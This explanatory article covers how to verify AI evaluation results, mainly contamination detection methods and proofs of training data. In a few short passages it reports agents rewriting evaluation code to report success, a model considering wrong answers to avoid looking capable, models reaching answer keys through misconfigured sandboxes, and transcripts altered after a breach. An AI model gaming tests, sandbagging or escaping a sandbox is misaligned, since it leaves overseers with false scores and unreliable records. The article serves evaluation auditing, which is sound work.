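# Checking the integrity of AI evaluations: training on test tasks, sandbox breaches and unfaithful reasoning

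## Three claims behind an evaluation result and what counts as evidence

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. A developer or an outside tester runs it under set conditions and usually reports the result as a score. These scores influence which models companies release, fund and deploy, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. People outside the developer's company rarely see the training data, the machines on which the test ran or the full record of the model's work. Checking the integrity of an evaluation means finding out whether the score was produced the way the developer describes.

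Suppose a developer announces that "the model solved 80% of 500 coding tasks in a sealed environment, and its reasoning shows no cheating." Besides the count of 400 solved tasks, a reader has to accept three claims. The training claim is that the model had not trained on the tasks or their answers. The announcement doesn't mention this, but if the claim is false, the model could have solved tasks from memory. The sandbox claim is that the environment stayed sealed, so the model could not fetch answers or change the scoring while it worked. The reasoning claim is that the model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answers. If it doesn't, the absence of cheating in that text is poor evidence that the model didn't cheat.

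### How a model learns and how a test runs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the two main stages of building a language model. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, the developer refines the model, and may do so by training it further on a chosen dataset or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward.

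Data contamination is the presence of test tasks, or their answers, in the data a model was trained on. It can happen in pre-training, when a crawl of the web picks up a page of tasks with their solutions, or in post-training, when a set of practice problems includes test tasks. Developers can filter their data for text that matches a test, but this misses soft contamination, which is training on reworded or equivalent versions of the tasks.

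A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench Verified, which closely resembles the invented test, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives a description of a software problem and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests check the repair itself, and others check that the change broke nothing else.

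For this kind of work, the model runs as an agent, which means it takes actions as well as writing answers. It writes a command, software called the scaffold executes it, and the model uses the output to decide its next step. This loop can run for a few steps or thousands, until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or cost. A larger piece of infrastructure, the harness, hosts the whole process and handles the grading. The 80% is a score for the model and scaffold together, since changing the scaffold can change the score. The research organisation Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

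Because an agent executes real commands, testers place it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what the model can reach or change. The transcript of a run contains the model's reasoning, its actions and the outputs it received. The surrounding system separately logs events such as network traffic or executed commands. If a program that the model started contacts an outside server, the network log may show the connection even if the transcript does not.

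Stated reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before or while answering. It appears in the transcript alongside the model's actions but is a weaker record. Whether a command ran is a matter of fact, but stated reasoning is more output from the model, and its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects the process that produced the answer, needs separate evidence.

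### Why a clean search proves less than a hit

Each of the three claims is that something is absent: test tasks in the training data, a way out of the sandbox, or an unstated source for an answer. One copy of a test task in the training data refutes the first claim as worded, and one connection to a forbidden server refutes the second. One answer that relied on something the stated reasoning left out shows that the reasoning cannot be taken as a full account. A search that finds no violation supports a claim only to the extent that it would have found one if it existed.

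In February 2026, when the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, OpenAI published an analysis in which it had probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model could reproduce the reference repair or word-for-word details of the problem description for some tasks. That was enough to refute the claim that these models had not trained on the benchmark's tasks. Part of the evidence came from GPT-5.2's stated reasoning on one task, where it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not, and gave the approximate date of the software release that introduced it.

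A checker can refute a claim without knowing how far the score is wrong. Suppose a checker of the invented result finds copies of five tasks, all of which the model solved. Excluding them leaves 395 solved out of 495, which still rounds to 80%. If the checker finds copies of 100 solved tasks instead, the score falls to 300 out of 400, or 75%. After finding only the first copy, the checker cannot tell which case applies.

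The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a search that finds nothing counts as evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a check flags 60% of contaminated models and 5% of clean ones. The 60% is its power, the probability that it detects a problem when there is one. Among 200 models, half of them contaminated, the check flags 60 contaminated models and 5 clean ones, and passes 40 contaminated and 95 clean. A pass therefore lowers a 50% suspicion of contamination only to about 30% (40 of 135), while a flag raises it to 92% (60 of 65).

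The same sum in general form is

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio.

For the claim that the model is contaminated, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and a flag has a ratio of 0.60/0.05, or 12. The probability of contamination after a test also depends on the probability before it. A pass lowers a 90% probability only to 79%, and a 10% probability to between 4% and 5%.

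More checks help if they fail in different ways. A second check with the same rates, whose misses are unrelated to those of the first, would bring the 30% down to about 15%. If both checks look for matching text and both miss reworded tasks, the second adds almost nothing.

Real checks vary widely in power. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) compared how well several of them distinguished datasets a model had seen in training from datasets it had not, using 11 openly available models with known training data. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a simple method based on how well the model predicts the text flagged 12% of the seen datasets, and the paper's own method flagged 89%. In the example above, a pass from the simple method would lower a 50% suspicion to 48%, and a pass from the better one would lower it to 10%.

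Those rates may not carry over to the invented result. The models were small by current standards, and the datasets were large bodies of text rather than 500 short tasks. The unseen datasets were also newer than the seen ones, so a check could have picked up differences between old and new text. But the comparison shows why "we checked for contamination and found none" is close to useless unless the developer also reports how often the check catches real contamination and how often it raises a false alarm.

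The same reasoning applies to searching transcripts for a breach or some other rare event, such as an agent deleting a database, an example given by Kirgis and colleagues. They advise designing the search for high recall (the share of real cases that it finds), because a person can look at the few hits and throw out the false ones.

### What a checker can see

The possible checks depend on what the checker can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) set out terms that later work has largely kept. With black-box access, the checker sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability the model gives each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). White-box access covers the model's weights and internal states, and lets the checker train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access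 means information about how the developer built and deployed the system. For the three claims, it helps to split this last category into access to the training data and access to the test infrastructure, because they help check different things.

| What the checker has | Training claim | Sandbox claim | Reasoning claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Can reveal memorised tasks; cannot show that there are none | Almost nothing about a past run | Experiments on the reasoning, if the developer reveals it |
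| Token probabilities | Statistical signs that a text is familiar | Almost nothing about a past run | Finer measurement of how answers shift when the reasoning changes |
| Weights | Further tests, using internal states | Almost nothing about a past run | Comparison of internal states with the stated reasoning |
| Training data | Direct search for copies and reworded versions | Nothing | Little directly |
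| Test infrastructure, with transcripts and logs | Answers picked up during the run, but not before it | Direct evidence | Actions to set beside the stated reasoning |

A higher level of access does not always include everything in the levels below it. White-box access typically leaves out the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, so a checker may have all of a model's weights and still be unable to search the training data for a copied task. Even the access in the top row of the table can be incomplete. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the raw chain of thought as a separate item that a company may grant or withhold. Lau and colleagues observe that the commercial interfaces to leading models expose little or no information about token probabilities,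 which rules out many of the stronger contamination checks for an ordinary outsider.

Access to the model does not make up for missing records of the test. Someone with the weights can usefully rerun the 500 tasks in a better sandbox, but the new run cannot show what the model reached in the old one. According to a 2026 commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, a contract clause promising isolation is no substitute for a dated record of each run that includes the harness version, the network rules and the model's configuration. Anthropic's misconfigured tests that year, in which models reached real outside systems, illustrate why such records are needed.

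Some questions only the developer can answer. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) proposes a disclosure form that accepts "unknown" as an entry if a reason is given: nobody outside could verify the point, nobody checked it, or the developer knows and will not say. That seems right, since an honest "unknown" is more useful to a reader than an empty field. Of the 38 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports the paper reviewed, 5% fully addressed whether the test tasks had been in the training data. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the figure is rough, but their disagreements cannot explain such a large shortfall in disclosure.

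### Four sources of error

A score can be wrong because of an honest error, a careless developer, a developer with a motive to mislead, or a model that interferes with the test. Evidence that helps rule out one of these causes may be useless for ruling out another.

Competent people can make honest errors. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a successor called SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones. The best score had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the model must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Rerunning the same test would have reproduced the misleading score. Software agents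 and experienced engineers found the problems by re-examining the tasks.

Tasks can also be missing from a run for innocent reasons. The Decoder reports that OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. If a model solved 80% of those 477 tasks, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 76% to 81%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved.

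Careless mistakes in an evaluation can be found by checking for them. The coding model IQuest-Coder outscored much larger models on SWE-bench, until an outside developer noticed that its test environment contained the projects' later history, including the fixes, and that the model had been reading them. *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*, published by ComplexDiscovery, describes a similar mistake by a tester. When the American firm Frontier Security evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3, a network setting meant for software maintenance left the benchmark's answer key within reach, and the model read it. Transcripts and configuration records are strong evidence of whether such a mistake occurred, since nobody has tried to doctor them. A sincere assurance that the environment was clean is weak evidence, because a careless developer would give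 it too.

Evidence that a developer selects is weaker when the developer has a motive to mislead. The Decoder reports that Meta admitted using a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model for a public leaderboard, so the score was not for the model that people could download. If a developer who had trained on the test tasks could provide a clean-looking sample of training data as easily as one who had not, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the sample should not change anyone's view of whether the developer trained on those tasks.

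In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) build this into a scale of four assurance levels. At the lowest, an auditor spends weeks or a few months with the system, largely trusts the company's statements and cannot detect intentional concealment. At the second, which takes months, the auditor also samples logs and training data and reruns some internal evaluations. This can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. The third level, which requires years of continuous access, is the first that would detect most concealment. The fourth is for a company that would compromise the monitoring itself. In January 2026 they judged that neither of the top two levels was feasible yet.

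That scale concerns deception by companies, but a model can also distort its own test when the developer is honest and careful. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success. They also cite a case in which OpenAI's o3, in its stated reasoning, considered answering physics questions wrongly so as not to look too capable, so interference can lower a score as well as raise it. Transcripts help catch carelessness, but they are less trustworthy when the model may have interfered. Angulo and colleagues hold that once a model has broken out of its sandbox, the transcript alone cannot establish what happened, and they point to the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which the transcripts had been altered. They also don't count telling the model not to look for answers as a safeguard, because it works only if the model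 obeys. To check for such interference, a checker needs logs from outside the sandbox, stored where the model cannot write. Even good logs cannot reveal whether the developer trained on the tasks months before the run.

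## Searching the training data for the test tasks

Someone with access to the training data can test the training claim most directly by searching the data for each test task. In a thorough search, they look first for matching words and then for reworded versions of the task.

### Matching words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The searcher splits each test task into overlapping n-grams, indexes them and checks the training data against the index. The searcher then flags any document that contains one of a task's n-grams, or a set proportion of them.

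Choosing n is difficult. Five-word runs such as "write a function that returns" occur throughout a code corpus, so searching for them raises many false alarms. Searching for long runs misses copies with light edits. If a task is 40 words long and the search looks for 13-word runs, changing the 13th, 26th and 39th words hides the copy, because no unchanged run is then longer than 12 words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compiles what nine model releases disclosed about their filters. The run lengths ranged from 10 to 20, and every method that a release named compared text. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a search by meaning but gave no details.

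Another option is to use short runs and give rare ones more weight. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, did this when they checked a small language model that they had built at the Chinese company Xpeng. They searched the pretraining corpus for 5-grams and scored each suspicious document as

0.75 × overlap with the question + 0.25 × overlap with the answer.

They counted a sample as contaminated if this score reached 0.8 or the answer overlap alone reached 0.5, and settled borderline cases with special rules and by hand. A document containing the whole question and none of the answer scores 0.75, just below the 0.8 threshold. A developer who reports finding no contamination should therefore publish the search's thresholds and error rates.

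### Matching meaning

To find reworded copies, the searcher uses an embedding model. It turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones.

MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, includes the task "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." In the training data of an open model, Spiesberger and colleagues found a function described as taking a list that may contain other lists and returning a flattened list of all elements. The longest run of words the two descriptions share is "nested list". The code also differs, since the benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the function in the training data calls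 itself on each inner list. A search for shared 13-word runs would miss this pair, but the embedding search found it, and a language model judged the two tasks equivalent.

This search needs a threshold as well. With the embedding model they used, fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were real duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A cut-off at 0.8 returns mostly real duplicates but misses many others, while a cut-off at 0.5 finds more of them but leaves far more pairs to judge. Other embedding models spread their similarities differently, so a threshold isn't reliable until someone has checked a sample of pairs by hand. Yang and colleagues used 0.8, followed by a language-model judge and human inspection, but they searched only their fine-tuning data and would have missed any reworded copies in the 6.2 trillion tokens of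 pretraining data.

Word matching is a poor substitute for this second stage. Spiesberger and colleagues reconstructed published filters and ran them on the duplicates they had confirmed. For CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, the best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed 0.6%. The model's developers had already filtered the data containing these duplicates, so the same methods would probably do better on raw data. Still, a clean result from all the filters combined barely changes the odds that any one reworded copy is present, since its likelihood ratio is about 0.9.

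### Reworded tasks in the Olmo 3 corpus

The model in that study was Olmo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, in two days on eight H100 chips. At that rate, the full pretraining corpus would take the same eight chips more than six months, which is manageable for a company that owns thousands of them. For each test task, a language model judged the 100 closest matches in each of five training datasets, and a stronger model rechecked the hits.

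Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate in the training data, as did 76% of the 468 CodeForces tasks. A training text counts as a duplicate here if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test task, which is a broad definition. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the problem statements differed and only the algorithm was the same. About a quarter were near-verbatim copies or paraphrases. MBPP includes exercises as basic as computing the volume of a sphere, which any large collection of code will contain even if nobody copied a test. Practice on such exercises is fair preparation if an MBPP score is only taken to mean that a model can write simple Python functions, but the duplicates undermine the score as evidence that the model can solve problems unlike those it has seen.

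The CodeForces figure is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a judge reading 100 unrelated pairs per task would wrongly find a duplicate for 63% of tasks. The judge raised no false alarms on 46 hand-labelled CodeForces pairs that were unrelated or only loosely related, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of 1%. The recheck by a stronger model reduces the risk. False alarms matter little for MBPP, because about 40% of the pairs sampled from the closest 0.1% were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain. Other errors make the figures too low, since the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test task was a special case of the training task, and 99% of the pretraining data was not searched.

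To measure how duplicates affect scores, the researchers split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 further on exact or reworded copies of one half, and tested it on both halves.

| Benchmark | Score before | After exact copies (trained half / other half) | After reworded copies (trained half / other half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% / 86.0–87.9% |
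| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% / 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |

On MuSR the gain reached 22 points, and it was as large on tasks that the model had not trained on. Part of this gain came from the worked solutions, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written. With solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the gain was 15 to 17 points. Scores on a related benchmark of detective stories did not change, but this is only weak evidence that the model had learned little beyond MuSR, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those stories from the start. Training on reworded copies of MBPP tasks also raised the score on another coding benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks like a real improvement in coding.

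The gains on the untouched half are a problem for a common way of estimating the effect of contamination, which is to remove the copied tasks and rescore the model on the rest. Yang and colleagues did this with the tasks their search had flagged, and IronLLM's scores changed by between −1.7 and +2.3 points across eight benchmarks. They concluded that contamination had little effect on their results. That comparison assumes the copies helped only on the copied tasks. In the MuSR experiment, removing the copied half would have changed the best score after training on reworded copies from 87.7% to 87.9%, which would still have included the 22-point gain.

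Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a proportion of copies meant to match real training data. They put four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR tasks into a set of 10,000 examples and trained three models on it for ten passes. On the other 125 tasks, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on the same set without the copies. Olmo 3 showed no such gap after five passes, and part of its later gap came from a fall in the score of the model trained without copies. The proportion of copies also looks high. It is an estimate from MBPP, and if every one of the 257 MBPP test tasks had four copies per 10,000 training texts, about one text in ten would duplicate a test task, unless many texts each matched several. MuSR had no duplicates in the data they searched. The experiment is good evidence that reworded copies can raise scores on tasks that nobody copied, but it doesn't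 measure how much they have raised published scores.

### Training with a known number of copies

Researchers can measure the effect more cleanly by controlling all of a model's training data from the start. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained dozens of small models, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set contains 5,000 competition problems with written solutions, about 1.4 million tokens in total, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data and about 20% of the smallest's.

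With ten or fewer copies of the test set in their training data, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply towards the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, even though the copies were a smaller share of their data. The loss on the test set, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, was much more sensitive and could reveal contamination even when scores had not improved. With a single copy, almost every model reached a lower loss than the researchers' fitted curve predicts for an uncontaminated model with unlimited computing power.

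When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. The models were very different from those in the MuSR experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A model with 344 million parameters can hardly do competition mathematics, so it can only get answers right by remembering them. The models in the MuSR experiments had 7 to 9 billion parameters and could already solve half or more of the tasks, so practice probably improved a skill they already had.

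Training contaminated models on up to 16 times as much text, all of it fresh, diluted the copies of the test and made the models worse at predicting it. This happened in the 34-million-parameter models when the training data held more than about 32 copies, and in the 93-million-parameter models when it held even one. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate set of practice problems lowered the test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies and raised it for those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models learned from the practice problems, but forgetting memorised solutions hurt them more than the learning helped.

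An auditor who finds 30 copies of a test in a corpus therefore cannot tell from that number alone how much the model's test score is inflated. The inflation also depends on the model's size, how much other text the developer used and what training came afterwards. The thresholds from these experiments may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker, usually a long random code, that a benchmark's creators put in its files. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks released in 2022, made the practice well known. A developer can search the training data for the string and drop every document that contains it. This search takes less compute than other corpus searches.

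An outsider can also use the canary string, by asking a finished model to complete it. If the model produces the code without web access and without having it in the prompt, the string was almost certainly in the training data. A random code of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to guess. The tasks themselves may not have been in the data, however, because people also quote canary strings in filtering code and in discussions of contamination.

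If the model can't complete the string, that is little evidence that the test tasks were absent from its training data. Someone who copies a few tasks into a blog post or a practice set has no reason to copy the string, and a reworded task won't contain it. A developer may have removed files containing the string but kept copies without it, or deleted the string and kept the tasks. The model may also have seen the string too rarely to reproduce it, just as ten copies of MATH were too few for Schaeffer and colleagues' models to recall the solutions usefully.

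### Data that the search leaves out

A search can miss copies of test tasks if it covers only the pretraining corpus, the most obvious place to look. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards good answers. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores as a test result, and the score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Simple word matching on that dataset would have caught the error, which the team has since fixed. We know about the mistake because the team published its data, so it is not evidence that developers with closed data make fewer such mistakes.

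Text generated by other models is harder to search for test tasks. Developers use models to rewrite good documents and create practice problems, and a model that has memorised a benchmark may reproduce its tasks in different words. Word matching will miss most of these. Searching the new model's training data also doesn't reveal what the model that generated the text was trained on.

Test tasks can enter training through reinforcement learning without appearing in any document. An environment gives the model a task and automatically grades the solutions the model writes. The task might exist only as a program that generates puzzles, or as a software project with hidden tests. Anyone searching for test tasks therefore has to list the environments and compare each of their tasks with the benchmark.

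A developer that buys training data has the files but may not know where their contents came from. A supplier that is asked for difficult coding problems might adapt them from a public benchmark. The contract might also prevent the developer from showing the data to an auditor.

### Proving which data produced the model

Even an auditor who searches everything has to trust that the developer handed over the real training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named this problem "proof of training data": the developer must convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular model. The idea of checking the training record is older. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that developers compute hashes of their data and settings and sign the result. A hash is a short code calculated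 from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters the file. The surest check on such a record is to repeat the training, which costs as much as the original run. The 2023 method is an attempt to avoid most of that cost:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every piece of data, combines the hashes with a random number and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed fixes both the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character of the data changes both.
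2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. These saved versions, called checkpoints, divide the run into segments.
3. Afterwards, the auditor receives the data, the settings and the checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and checks that the run started and ended with the right weights.
4. For each segment, the auditor samples about 1% of the data and measures how well the checkpoints before and after it predict those texts. A model briefly fits text it has just seen better than other text, so the improvement should appear in the right segment. If the claimed order were false, about half of the sampled texts would improve by more than the median. The chance of 70 or more out of 100 doing so would be about 1 in 25,000.
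5. The auditor retrains any segment that looks wrong, for example because the weights moved unusually far, along with a few chosen at random, and compares the results with the checkpoints.

The tests on samples use about 1.3% of the original computation, and retraining one segment in 20 adds about 5%. The auditor needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, and the developer has to trust the auditor with its data, weights and code. The method requires the data to be fixed in advance, which rules out reinforcement learning, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also noted. The ZebraLogic puzzles got into Olmo 3 during reinforcement learning.

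Choi and colleagues say that their method does not catch small additions of data, which is its main weakness for finding hidden test tasks. In their experiments on a model with 124 million parameters, the smallest addition they tried was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. The whole MATH test set is less than a seventeenth of that size. Retraining randomly chosen segments also tends to miss data added to only a few of them. An auditor who retrains five of 100 segments at random has a 97% chance of picking at least one with undeclared data if the developer added it to 50 segments, but only a 5% chance if the developer added it to one.

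Later work has tried to remove the need to trust the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about the hidden data. The survey treats proofs of training as prototypes, in large part because they take so much computation. One of the faster systems takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters.

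Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a faster method with a weaker guarantee. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights at every training step and replays a random 1% of the steps to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. This slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. An outsider can then check whether a given text was in the training data without seeing the rest of it. The guarantee holds only if the developer can't forge a protected piece of software that runs on the developer's own machines. Because the record stores hashes of the text, it can reveal an exact copy of a test task but not a reworded one.

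Small additions are hard to catch here too. Replaying 1% of training steps has a 95% chance of catching undeclared data spread over 300 steps, but only about a 10% chance if the data is confined to ten. The whole MATH test set would fit into three steps of the size used in the 2023 experiments. An auditor could insist on more replays, at a higher cost to the developer.

Liu and Sharma describe their system as the first of its kind to work on a billion-parameter language model at a practical cost, and they offer it for academic and open-weight models. If they are right, no frontier developer had publicly proved by September 2026 what data it trained on.

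## Testing a model for signs that it has seen the tasks

A checker who cannot search the training data can still look for traces of the test in the finished model. The model's answers alone can provide strong evidence. For example, OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified came mostly from asking models questions.

### Asking a model to complete a task

The simplest recall test gives a model the start of a task and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this test raises false alarms on seven open models, using 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, so no model can have memorised them.

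No model exactly completed an AIME problem when given 40% or 60% of it. When given 80%, the models exactly completed 8.6% of the problems overall and 6.2% of the 2026 problems. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess without having seen the problem.

Looser matching makes this worse. On MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems, Anand also counted a match when roughly three quarters of the remaining words appeared in the right order. By that rule, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matched 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left but only 5.5% of those with at least 25. He recommends leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete and giving it at most 60% of the problem.

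Another safeguard is to give the same fragment to models from other families. If they complete it too, the ending is probably predictable. Excluding these matches lowered the share of matches from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3 and from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which suggests that the Qwen model did recall some of the problems. The control would also discard any problem that all the families had memorised, and a benchmark as old as MATH could well contain some.

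Recall tests can also miss contamination. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each. Anand found that a reasoning model DeepSeek fine-tuned from it completed only 2.6%. The fine-tuning may have stopped the model from reciting the problems without removing what it had learned from them, but nobody has tested this directly for these two models.

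### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

A checker can also ask the model for a task's reference solution. OpenAI did this before it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference fix and hidden tests, and it could try different prompts over 15 turns. A judge model graded how much new, task-specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

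The check for leaks was necessary because the questioner, GPT-5, knew the answers. In one exchange, it hinted that a login function in the web framework Django should not query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 then wrote a fix that makes the function stop early if either the username or the password is missing, exactly as the reference fix does. A programmer could have guessed the username condition from the hint, but the hint had not mentioned passwords. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another project's code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

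These answers don't prove that the benchmark's own files were in the training data, because the models could have learned the fixes from the public software projects that the tasks come from. Each task's ID includes the number of the public code change behind it. Learning the fixes this way would still be contamination, but a checker looking only for traces of the benchmark's files, such as a canary string, could have missed it.

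More evidence came from mistakes in the benchmark. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, one hidden test requires a function called "get_annotation", but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score. A capable model might guess a few such names from a project's conventions, but 31 successes are hard to explain without some recall.

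If a model without prior knowledge could pass none of the 82 flawed tasks, its score could not exceed 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so models had little room to improve without recall.

OpenAI published one recall example per company and no count of the affected tasks, so its evidence doesn't show how much of any model's score came from memory. The same questioning does not find strong recall on every benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI recommended until it found the broken tasks, the questioning turned up fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference fix.

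### Sampling many answers

Another method that needs only the model's answers is to sample many of them for the same task. A model that has memorised one answer should give nearly the same text each time, while other models' answers should vary more. Sela (2026) tried this in *No Memorization, No Detection* on models of 70 million to 410 million parameters that had been fine-tuned on known numbers of copies of test tasks.

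The accuracy of sampling depended on how much of the model the fine-tuning could change. When fine-tuning updated all the weights of the largest model on ten copies of some school mathematics problems, sampling distinguished seen from unseen problems with 96% accuracy. When fine-tuning trained only a small add-on, with about 0.2% as many parameters, accuracy was 51%, no better than guessing. A simple test using token probabilities still reached 78% on that second model, which had learned from the test problems without memorising their answers word for word.

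With a single copy, sampling did no better than chance in any of the nine settings Sela tried on the largest model. He chose the cut-offs that gave the best accuracy on the same examples he used to measure it. This inflates the results for all the methods, so a result of 55% or 58% means little, but it can't explain a gap as large as the one between 51% and 78%.

### Comparing the published order with shuffles

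Many benchmarks circulate as a file with the tasks in a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may have learned that order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test based on this. The checker must be able to get the probability the model assigns to any chosen text, but doesn't need the model's weights or training data.

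Suppose the benchmark's creators shuffled the tasks before publishing them. A model that never saw the file may still prefer some orders to others, for example those with similar tasks side by side. But it has no information about which order the creators happened to publish. If the checker makes m new shuffles and ranks them together with the published version by probability, the published version is equally likely to land in any of the m + 1 places. This gives

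p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1).

The p-value is the probability that a clean model would rank the published order at least this high.

If the published order beats all 99 shuffles, p = 1/100, or 0.01. If four shuffles beat it, p = 0.05, and if 40 do, p = 0.41, which is no evidence of contamination. With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01, even if the model has memorized the whole file. To reach a p-value of one in a million, the checker would need 999,999 shuffles and would have to run the whole test set through the model for each one.

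Oren and colleagues avoid this cost by cutting the file into pieces, for example 50 pieces of 20 tasks. For each piece, the checker calculates

s = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of shuffled orders.

For a clean model, these differences should average about zero. If they average 2 with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error over 50 pieces is 5/√50, or 0.71. The average is then 2.8 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. The p-value can be far smaller if the model has memorized the order well. The calculation is approximate, but it can give a small p-value even when the published order doesn't score higher than nearly every shuffle.

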